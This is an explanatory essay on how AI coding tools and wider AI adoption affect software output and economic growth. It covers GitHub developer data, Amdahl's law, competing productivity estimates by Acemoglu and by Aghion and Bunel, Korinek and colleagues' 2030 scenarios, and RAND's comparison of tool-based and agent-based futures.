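After writing code, developers save related changes as a "commit", propose one or more commits as a pull request, and eventually package the project as a release that people can install. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at each of these stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

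The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group was also using AI undetected. As a check, the same method was applied to two coding products without AI, and the effects were very small.

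Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding more independent agents brought it to 180%. The gains were much smaller for work closer to a finished product.

| Output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1.0 = no AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
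| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180% figure is an average of each developer's percentage gain, not the increase in their combined commits. The two differ because less active developers gained more. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The figures for releases come from a much smaller group, because the method leaves out anyone who had made no release in the eleven weeks before adopting the tool. Some of the drop between commits and releases may therefore come from counting a different group of developers.

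Even so, much of the gain may plausibly be lost before the code becomes a finished product, partly because the code has to be reviewed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to merging.

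The company kept up mainly by having people check less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company therefore gained some of its speed by giving up part of the human checking that makes AI an assistant.

Another reason is that code that works on its own still has to work with the rest of the program, and someone has to decide whether a new feature belongs there and when the whole is ready to release. AI can write a large share of the code without adding much to the total. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions (small blocks of code) in the United States, but that this has increased programmers' contributions by only 3.6%. People would presumably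 have written much of that code themselves without AI.

Finally, people have to want the product. Demirer and colleagues studied four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all in one of the others. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps now fail to attract even a modest number of users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

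### Amdahl's law

A simple formula shows why a large gain on one task can become a small gain overall. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers that split a calculation between several processors. If a task fills a share $s$ of the working week and AI makes it $k$ times faster, total output becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

times what it was before. The first term in the denominator is the time for everything AI does not speed up, and the second is the time the faster task still needs.

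Suppose a lawyer spends 30% of a 40-hour week, or 12 hours, reviewing contracts. If AI doubles the speed of reviewing, the same work takes 34 hours rather than 40. If the lawyer uses the other six hours to take on more cases, output rises by about 18%, since 1/(0.70 + 0.15) ≈ 1.18. If reviewing took no time, the rest of the work would still take 28 hours, so output could rise by 43% at most.

| Share of the week that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
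|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5% | +10% | +11% |
| 30% | +18% | +37% | +43% |
| 60% | +43% | +117% | +150% |
| 90% | +82% | +426% | +900% |

Doing 60% of the week's work twice as fast saves as much time as doing 30% of it instantly. So once AI is fast at a task, extending it to other tasks helps more than making it faster still. Time that people spend checking its output also reduces the gain. If AI did the reviewing instantly but the lawyer spent three hours a week checking it, the week's work would take 31 hours, and output could rise by at most 29%.

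The GitHub results, a 17-fold increase in lines of code and a 30% increase in releases, are about what the formula would predict if writing code had made up a quarter of the work behind each release. This estimate is rough, because lines of code are a poor measure of speed.

Amdahl's law assumes that people can move the time they save to the work that still needs them. This is realistic for a lawyer who does every part of the job, but less so for a company whose programmers have become faster and whose reviewers have not. Demirer and colleagues model this second case. At each stage, developers combine the work from the previous stage with a fixed amount of human effort. If AI multiplies the incoming work by $A$, the output of the stage rises by a factor of

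$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ is roughly the percentage by which output rises when the incoming work rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace another. When $\sigma$ is below one, inputs are hard to substitute for each other, so extra code is of little use without extra review.

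If $\sigma$ is 0.5, this formula is Amdahl's law with $\theta$ in place of the share of the week. Demirer and colleagues estimate that $\sigma$ is 0.25. With $\theta$ at 30%, doubling the incoming work would raise the stage's output by 11%, and unlimited incoming work would raise it by only 13%. The gain shrinks again at each later stage that depends on human effort. An AI tool that modestly speeds up the final stages can therefore increase releases more than one that greatly speeds up coding.

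Both formulas assume that the kind of work stays the same, so they can underestimate the speedup. Developers told METR that they now choose tasks that AI is good at. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers produced about 86% more pull requests, probably because AI let people who had written little code write more. A firm can also move staff from writing to reviewing, or let AI do more of the reviewing. Each of these changes raises the limit, though the last also reduces human control.

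### Quality, whole firms and newer models

These studies measure speed and quantity better than quality. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would not reveal code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Some developers in METR's second trial said that they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests depending on whether they could use AI, so even in the timed tasks, the work produced with and without AI was not always equivalent.

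AI can also increase output more than it increases value. A developer who uses AI to build a feature that nobody had thought worth building has done more work, but the feature may have little value. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, it asked separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. It describes surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence, because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

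The studies also don't show how AI affects a whole firm. A count of pull requests leaves out design, meetings, the training of junior staff, whether customers paid for the result, and what the AI cost. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The monthly cost may still be low compared with an engineer's salary, but the study does not compare it with any financial benefit. Because the study covers a single firm, it also cannot show how much the results depended on that firm's budget, training or review rules.

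The results also go out of date quickly. Participants in Demirer and colleagues' study adopted their tools by the end of 2025, and He and colleagues' data end in April 2026, before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4.8. The GitHub results suggest that each generation of tools has added to the gain, so newer models may well increase it further.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from practice. He and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking for a rise in output after each of three major model releases. They then ran the same test on a made-up release date in August 2025, when none of the three models came out, and found just as large an effect. Developers were using AI more every month, so the test would have shown a rise after almost any date.

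## How much economic growth does it add?

A common way to estimate AI's effect on growth is to multiply what it saves on each task by that task's share of the economy. Two well-known estimates use the same formula, but one puts the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) at 0.66% over ten years and the other at 6.8%. They differ entirely because the economists put different numbers into the formula. Even the larger figure would leave growth within its historical range.

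### From one task to the whole economy

The formula comes from a theorem the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the percentage cost saving multiplied by the task's share of GDP. If contract review made up 0.1% of GDP and AI cut its cost by 20%, TFP would rise by 0.02%.

Cheaper contract review also leads clients to ask for more reviews, moves some lawyers to other work, and changes prices. Under Hulten's theorem, these effects add almost nothing to the total when the change is small, so only the direct saving matters. The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which people and capital are already about where they are worth most, so moving a few of them from one task to another gains almost nothing. The total is also the same whether AI saves the money by augmenting the lawyer or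 by automating the review.

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate AI's effect on the US economy over ten years:

$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{share exposed} \times \text{share worth automating} \times \text{labour cost saving} \times \text{labour share}$$

"Worth automating" is slightly misleading, because Acemoglu includes tasks that AI only helps people do. He took the four inputs from different places:

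- The share of the economy exposed to AI is 20%. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks by how much of each one AI could do, including with software that developers might later build on language models. Acemoglu counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half, and weighted occupations by their total wages.
- The share of exposed work on which AI would pay for itself is 23%. Svanberg and colleagues estimated this for computer vision (software that interprets images), and Acemoglu applied it to all AI.
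- The saving in labour costs is 27%. This is the average of two results: 40% from an online experiment by Noy and Zhang, in which people used ChatGPT for short writing tasks, and 14% from the study of customer-support staff by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond.
- Labour's share of costs in the exposed work is 53.5%. The formula needs this because AI saves on wages, and firms also pay for buildings and equipment.

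Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6%, the share of the economy that AI would affect within ten years. Multiplying the other two gives an overall cost saving of 14.4% on that work. The resulting estimate is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. It is low mainly because AI would affect so little of the economy. Even if AI did all the affected work with no labour cost, the formula would give only about 2.5%.

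Acemoglu thinks 0.66% is probably too high. The experiments he used tested what he calls easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between actions and results. Later uses of AI will include hard tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, where the right answer depends on context and may never become clear. He assumes that at most 73% of the exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves only 7% of labour costs on the rest. These assumptions, which he calls speculative, lower the estimate to 0.53%.

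### Why the same formula gives ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs. The last column below shows how changing each input alone affects Acemoglu's estimate.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's estimate with this input changed |
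|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 | |

The estimate depends most on exposure. Aghion and Bunel took their 60% exposure figure from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities an occupation requires instead of its tasks. Aghion and Bunel also cite two task-based estimates, 19.9% and 18.5%, which are both close to Acemoglu's figure. If they had used 20%, their total would have been 2.3% instead of 6.8%. The 6.8% may well be too high, because a broad measure of exposure probably includes a lot of work that AI would help with only slightly, and their formula applies the same 40% saving to all the exposed work that gets automated.

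Aghion and Bunel's second input is easier to defend. Svanberg and colleagues found that AI was worth its cost for 23% of computer-vision tasks at the time of their study. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs will keep falling by 22% a year, which would raise the share to about 50% within ten years.

Acemoglu's estimate of cost savings differs from Aghion and Bunel's because they interpreted much the same experiments differently. Acemoglu left out the GitHub Copilot trial, which found a gain of 56%, because its programming task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it. For customer support, they used the gain of about 25% that staff reached after a few months with the assistant, instead of the 14% average.

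Aghion and Bunel's own range is even wider than the gap between the two estimates, running from 0.07 points a year with the lowest inputs they consider reasonable to 1.24 with the highest. The formula therefore won't narrow the answer much until economists agree on exposure and costs. They also tried a method that avoids the four inputs. AI would add 1.3 points a year if it raised productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it raised it as much as digital technology did in the United States around 2000. But this method assumes that AI is comparable to those technologies, which is much of the question. It also attributes the whole rise in growth in each period to the technology, though some of that rise probably had other causes.

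People often quote Acemoglu's estimate as 0.71%, the figure in his draft of April 2024, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The published article uses a labour share of 53.5% and estimates 0.66%. The difference can also be seen in the row for labour share, where 57% gives exactly 0.71%. Aghion and Bunel say they took their 57% from Acemoglu.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) still uses the old figure of 0.71%. It describes the gap between that figure and Korinek and Suh's scenario of 18% growth a year as 25-fold, but 0.71% is a ten-year total and 18% is an annual rate. Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth, while Korinek and Suh's scenario adds about 16, more than 200 times as much.

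### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by the start of 2030. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic sells AI, though they state that the views are their own. They do not say how likely any scenario is.

Their approximate formula for TFP is similar to Acemoglu's. It multiplies together the share of tasks that AI affects, the share of that work people actually do with AI, the gain on that work, and labour's share of income. For mid-2026, they estimate the first share at 14%, mostly from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and the second at 10%, from a government survey of firms. On these estimates, AI would already be involved in about 1.4% of the economy's work.

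| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that augments people | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
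| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, the formula gives 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.72%, where 0.30 is the natural logarithm of 1.35, representing a 35% productivity gain. This is close to Acemoglu's result because the inputs are close. AI is involved in 4% of the economy's work, compared with his 4.6%, and a 35% productivity gain equals a 26% cost cut, compared with his 27%. The main difference is timing, since Korinek and colleagues' scenario reaches its gain by 2030 and Acemoglu's takes ten years.

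The gain per task is quite uncertain even today. Korinek and colleagues start from gains of 35–57%, in line with field trials and results from leading firms. They also cite an estimate based on conversations with Claude, which implies that people do the work about five times as fast. In their modest scenario the gain never exceeds 35%, and even in the extreme one it stays below a factor of five through 2030.

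### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In all three scenarios GDP rises at least twice as much as TFP. TFP holds the quantity of capital fixed, but AI also leads firms to build up more of it. When AI automates a task, the firm spends on computers what it used to spend on wages. The return on capital rises, and people invest more. As an approximation,

$$\Delta \text{GDP} \approx \Delta \text{TFP} + \text{capital share} \times \Delta \text{capital}.$$

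In the modest scenario this is 0.7% + 0.4 × 2.3% ≈ 1.6%. Acemoglu makes the same kind of adjustment and estimates that GDP will be 0.93–1.16% higher after ten years if capital grows in proportion to productivity, and at most about 1.4–1.56% higher if investment responds as strongly as it did to earlier automation.

Applying his simpler rule to Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% gives a rise in GDP of about 11% over ten years. An economy that would have grown by 2% a year would then grow by about 3%. This is a large improvement by recent standards but far below the 30% a year that some observers treat as the threshold for transformative AI.

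The GDP gains in the larger scenarios depend heavily on how much capital people are willing to supply. When Korinek and colleagues varied this assumption, the gain ranged from 6.4% to 10% in the substantial scenario and from 21% to 43% in the extreme scenario. GDP can also overstate how much better off people are because, as Acemoglu points out, some of the extra output goes into building machines rather than into things people consume.

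### The scenario closest to task-assisting AI

The modest scenario best matches task-assisting AI. Half of AI use augments people and half automates tasks, so AI does about 2% of the economy's work outright and helps people with another 2%. People gain one new task for every two that AI automates. By 2030, GDP is higher by about ten months of ordinary growth.

The match is only approximate, because an automated task may still be part of a job that a person directs, and the scenario does not specify who sets and checks the work.

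In the substantial scenario, three quarters of AI use automates tasks, and growth reaches 5.4%, compared with a dot-com boom peak of 4.7% in the US in 1999. That is faster than the ordinary growth expected from task-assisting AI, though one year of it would not be an industrial revolution. The extreme scenario would be transformative if growth stayed at 15%, since income per person would double about every five years.

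But the smaller share of automation in the modest scenario doesn't explain its small productivity gain, because the TFP formula doesn't include that share. The share affects GDP mainly because automation requires more capital. Korinek and colleagues' simplified equations give a GDP gain of about 9% for the substantial scenario, slightly more than their full model does. If AI only augmented people and everything else stayed the same, the equations would give about 5%. An assistant that people used as widely as AI in the substantial scenario would therefore add about three times as much to GDP as AI does in the modest scenario.

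Korinek and colleagues' survey of 10,980 US adults supports the same conclusion. The median respondent expected slightly less than half of AI use in 2030 to be automation, about the same share as in the modest scenario, but expected AI to be able to do much more than in that scenario. When the researchers ran the answers through their model, the median GDP gain was 8.6%. Most respondents were not experts, so this is weak evidence about the future, but it does show that AI could assist about as often as it automates and still add a lot to growth.

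### Where the formula works and where it fails

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. When a task becomes much cheaper, it usually accounts for a smaller share of spending, so further savings on it matter less and bottlenecks elsewhere increasingly limit the total gain. Korinek and colleagues' full model allows for this. In the extreme scenario, it gives a TFP gain of 13.4%, compared with 14.4% from the simple formula. This error is small compared with the tenfold disagreement about the inputs.

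The saving used in the formula must also last until the work is finished. Using the GitHub gain in commits instead of the much smaller gain in releases would greatly overestimate the effect on output.

A more serious limitation is that Acemoglu's calculation assumes a fixed set of tasks. It counts savings on existing work and leaves out new products and new ways of organising work. Applied to electricity in 1900, it would have counted the savings from replacing steam engines with electric motors but missed most of the later gains from redesigned factories.

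Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity more than savings on existing ones. He left them out partly because he thinks AI developers are not focusing on creating useful new work for people. He also expects some new tasks to be harmful, such as making deepfakes or manipulative advertising. In an example based on a study of social media, AI appears to raise GDP by 2% but lowers welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. He calls this attempt very speculative, and it is better read as a warning that GDP can rise while welfare falls than as a forecast.

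He also leaves out improvements in tasks that machines already do, arguing that generative AI mostly affects other tasks. Korinek and colleagues leave them out as well but say the omission could be important.

The formula also gives a rise in the level of output rather than a permanent rise in growth. If AI makes 5% of the economy's work cheaper over ten years and then stops spreading or improving, growth returns to its old rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this pattern to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until most people had one. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. In this projection, the boost to annual growth is strongest in the early 2030s and eventually falls below 0.04 percentage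 points.

### Acemoglu's critics and his replies

Aghion and Bunel mainly object to the 23% share. They argue that using it for the next decade means assuming AI will not get any cheaper, and that computer vision may be a poor guide to language models, which have improved faster. Acemoglu concedes that he had no comparable estimate for other kinds of AI, but replies that cheaper chips do not make AI cheaper by the same proportion, because firms must also pay for programming and data. If the cost of computer vision fell by 10% a year, which he considers aggressive, the share would rise to 30% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%.

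The critics' argument is stronger, since it would be surprising if AI became no cheaper to use in ten years. But using Aghion and Bunel's 50% in Acemoglu's formula raises his estimate only to 1.4%, so most of the gap would remain.

Acemoglu and Korinek also disagree about hard tasks. Acemoglu argues that hard tasks provide no reliable record of who did well, so AI has to learn from what people usually do and tends to end up about as good as the average person. According to AI Frontiers, Korinek thinks difficulty is a matter of degree and that AI will gradually learn harder work as it improves. AI has already passed medical licensing and bar exams, for example.

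Exam results are weak evidence against Acemoglu, because exam questions have known answers and so are closer to the tasks he considers easy. Mertens and colleagues' ratings are better evidence, because AI's success rose across many kinds of ordinary written work at once. But METR found in late 2026 that AI was weak at work that requires judgment, which is roughly what Acemoglu would predict.

AI Frontiers treats the distinction between easy and hard tasks as the main reason for Acemoglu's low estimate, but if AI saved as much on hard tasks as on easy ones, his estimated gain would rise only from 0.53% to 0.66%. To raise it further, progress on hard tasks would also have to increase the share of the economy exposed to AI or the share where using it is profitable.

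Acemoglu also gives reasons to think his estimate is too high. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and many exposed tasks are in small and medium-sized firms, which he expects to adopt AI slowly. Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, which can take decades. He left both problems out of the calculation, so they partly offset the falling costs he also left out. The 2019 figure is old, but Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in only 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026, still well below Acemoglu's 4.6%.

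His most important assumption is probably that AI will not greatly speed up science within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave out faster research, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. Korinek and colleagues include it, but even in their extreme scenario it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. They think this is likely an underestimate, because new ideas don't lead to better AI in their model.

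## What would make growth transformative instead?

Growth could become transformative if AI took over nearly all the tasks people do, or if it replaced researchers and new ideas came much faster. In either case, the number of people would no longer limit output. An AI assistant leaves that limit in place because people must still direct it.

### Why the last tasks matter most

How tightly people limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions. For example, a hundred extra contract reviews are worth nothing to a client if nobody has time to negotiate the contracts. At an elasticity of one, each task keeps the same share of total spending however cheap it becomes. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, at which spending shifts towards the tasks that have not become cheaper.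 Their figure derives from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below one to above one.

In a simplified version of their model, people do all the work and can move freely between tasks. Suppose AI then makes some tasks completely free, and those tasks used to account for a share $s$ of spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, output per worker rises by a factor of

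$$\frac{1}{(1-s)^2}.$$

If $s$ is 20%, output rises by a factor of 1.56, in two equal steps. First, the free tasks become available without limit, and people substitute them for other things as far as they can, which raises output by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Then the fifth of the workforce that used to do those tasks moves to the remaining ones, which raises output by another factor of 1.25. If $s$ is 50%, each step doubles output, so the total factor is 4.

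For any elasticity $\sigma$ below one, the factor is $(1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$. The table shows how much the result depends on $\sigma$.

| Share of spending that becomes free | Output per worker, $\sigma = 0$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

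The column for an elasticity of zero is Amdahl's law with an instantaneous task. At an elasticity of one or more, a single free task would make output infinite. That is absurd as a prediction, but it shows why a model's assumption about elasticity can matter more than its assumptions about AI.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves. Raising the automated share from 98% to 99% therefore increases output by the same factor as raising it from zero to 50%. At 98%, everyone is working on the remaining 2% of tasks, so automating half of those tasks frees half the workforce.

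A bottleneck can still leave a lot of room for growth. If setting, connecting and checking the work made up 10% of spending, and AI made everything else free, output could rise a hundredfold before people became the limit. This source of growth would then end, because the bottleneck limits the level of output. The growth rate until then depends on how long the change takes. A fourfold increase adds about 7% a year if it takes twenty years and 2% a year if it takes seventy.

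### When machines can build machines

Adding more and more machines to an economy without adding people normally brings diminishing returns. A lawyer gains a lot from a first computer and very little from a third. Growth has therefore depended on technology that makes people more productive, which has advanced by about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. The central question in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* is whether AI will make machines a close enough substitute for people that machines alone can drive growth.

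The simplest case is one where machines can do every job, including building more machines. If $A$ is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, $s$ is now the share of output that people save and invest, and $d$ is the share of machines that wear out, the stock of machines grows at a rate of

$$sA - d.$$

Suppose a machine can build half a machine a year, people invest 25% of output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines grows by 7.5% a year, and output soon grows at nearly the same rate, even without better technology. If better designs double $A$, the growth rate rises to 20%, and it keeps rising as long as $A$ does.

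Land and other natural resources could slow this down, because machines cannot make more of them. They receive less than 5% of income at present. In a model where that share stays at 5%, growth settles at

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1 - \bar{\alpha}},$$

where $g_A$ is the rate of technological progress and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the share of income that goes to inputs people can accumulate. Today that is mainly capital, at about 33%, so technological progress of 1% a year gives growth of 1.5%. If machines could also replace labour, the share would be 95% and growth would be 20%. Scarce land would stop growth from accelerating forever, but growth could still be transformative. The assumption of a constant share is important, though. If other inputs could not easily replace natural resources, their share would rise towards 100% and growth would eventually stall.

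People may also prefer to get some services from other people even when a machine could provide them. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* reports Korinek's suggestion that these might include childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. If people spent most of their extra income on these services, the number of people would still limit the supply of much of what consumers value.

### Why replacing researchers differs from helping them

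New ideas raise the productivity of everyone who uses them, so faster research could speed up growth even if people kept doing most other work. But ideas tend to get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues write the growth rate of the stock of ideas as

$$g_A = \nu R^{\lambda} A^{\phi - 1},$$

where $A$ is now the stock of ideas, $R$ is research effort and $\nu$ is a constant. Because $\phi$ is below one, growth slows as ideas accumulate unless research effort keeps rising. Using estimates by Bloom and colleagues, they calculate that 1% more research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 0.35%.

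If an assistant made every researcher 50% more productive, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 15% higher than without it, but growth would then return to its old rate. Growth stays higher only if research effort keeps growing faster, and the number of human researchers cannot do that for long because the population grows slowly. AI researchers could multiply as fast as companies could build computers to run them. If research effort grew by 20% a year, ideas would eventually grow by about 7% a year, compared with the 1.67% that Korinek and colleagues assume without AI. An assistant could have the same effect only if it kept improving at that pace, and only until the tasks left to human researchers became the bottleneck.

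These gains arrive slowly. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, research effort in 2030 is about 32% higher than it would be without AI. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but the increase by 2030 is only 0.6%. The effect is also small because the model assumes that AI increases research effort only by making the economy richer, which enlarges research budgets, and that physical tasks continue to limit research. The result is good evidence that ordinary research takes a long time to produce gains, but weak evidence about research in which AI produces better AI.

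Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, looks at how much AI could speed up a single field, such as cancer drugs or software design. The answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. If the elasticity is again 0.5, his formula for how fast the field advances, compared with a laboratory that has the same budget and only human researchers, reduces to

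$$\frac{1}{\left[(1-\gamma) + \gamma/\sqrt{C}\,\right]^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of tasks that machines do, and $C$ is a machine's output per dollar divided by a person's. If machines do half the tasks at a hundredth of the cost, research goes 3.3 times as fast. If they do that half for free, it goes 4 times as fast. If they do three quarters of the tasks at a hundredth of the cost, it goes 9.5 times as fast.

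Jones uses this to study what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the "marginal returns to intelligence". If AI becomes 1% more productive at the tasks it already does, research speeds up by 1% times the share of the research budget spent on machines. That share falls as AI improves, because cheap tasks take up little of the budget. In the example where AI does half the tasks, the share is 50% when machines and people cost the same, but only 9% when machines are a hundred times cheaper. Making AI another 10% more productive at that point would speed up research by less than 1%.

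A very capable AI system could transform one step of research without transforming the field. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures, but a new cancer drug still has to be tested in cells, animals and people. Software research has fewer physical steps, which is one reason arguments for very fast growth usually start there. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI could automate most AI research within a few years and might then compress years of progress into months, though it acknowledges great uncertainty.

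### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) compares two extreme futures without presenting either as a forecast. In "Tool World", AI consists of specialised systems that only assist people. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any job at least as well as an average person, work without supervision, and multiply as companies build more computers.

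In Tool World, output depends on physical capital $K$, technology $A$ and the number of human workers $L$:

$$Y = K^{0.35}(AL)^{0.65}.$$

In Agent World, $N$ agents join the workforce, and each does the work of $\omega$ people:

$$Y = K^{0.35}\left[A(L + \omega N)\right]^{0.65}.$$

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has and how many agents each unit of hardware can run. In both worlds, technology improves through research, and ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive by a fixed percentage, while in Agent World, agents do research themselves and so add to the number of researchers.

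Nobody knows the right values for most of the inputs related to AI, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025–2045, with a different random combination each time. The main ranges were:

- Tools make researchers 10–90% more productive.
- An agent does the work of 1–10 people in ordinary jobs and of 1–20 people in research.
- Society invests 0.3–10% of GDP in computing hardware each year.
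- The number of agents that a unit of hardware can run varies by a factor of 1,000.
- At some date between 2026 and 2030, agents can start to replicate themselves, so that falling computing costs increase their number faster than hardware alone would.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual GDP growth, 2025–2045 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual GDP growth, 2025–2045 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
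| Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 its GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few extreme runs raise that average a lot, including some in which Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude richer. Median growth was 4.6% in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World. Over twenty years, that difference would make Agent World's economy only about 1.7 times as large, which is a better guide to a typical run.

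Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs Agent World had little computing hardware, or needed a lot of it for each agent, and the agents were not much better than people. In the equations, human researchers in Agent World also get no boost from tools, so a few mediocre agents could contribute less than the tools would have.

The size of the gap depended most on how many agents the hardware could run and how much society invested in hardware. Growth also rose disproportionately once agents made up nearly all researchers. Agent World gained little when agents were under 25% of the research workforce, but its lead by 2045 was very large when they were over 90%. Sytsma's text variously gives that lead as more than 15, at least 25 and more than 30 percentage points a year. Sytsma infers that partial use of AI researchers may capture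 only a fraction of the benefits. This inference is fairly weak because the runs with the most AI researchers also tend to have the most agents doing ordinary work, and either could have caused the growth.

### What the RAND gap measures

Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. He calls Agent World's advantage "unsurprising" because Tool World, unlike Agent World, by definition cannot grow beyond the limits set by the human population.

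Tool World is also defined strictly, since its tools raise output only by helping researchers. A tool that saves a lawyer five hours of contract review a week adds nothing directly to output, because the production equation has no term for it. The boost to researchers also stays the same for all twenty years, so the tools never improve. As a result, Tool World's GDP in 2045 is only 3% higher than it would be with no AI. In Korinek and colleagues' equations, widely used assistants produced a larger gain than that by 2030.

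The assumptions behind Agent World, by contrast, are generous. An agent is never less productive than an average worker, and agents and people are perfect substitutes. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if the two needed each other, and cites studies suggesting that people and today's AI do. He also assumes that workers find new roles without disruption, that electricity supply does not limit agents, and that developers have made agents safe. The comparison therefore changes both AI's capability and its independence, so it is better evidence about the value of an unlimited supply of human-level workers than about the value of letting a given system act alone.

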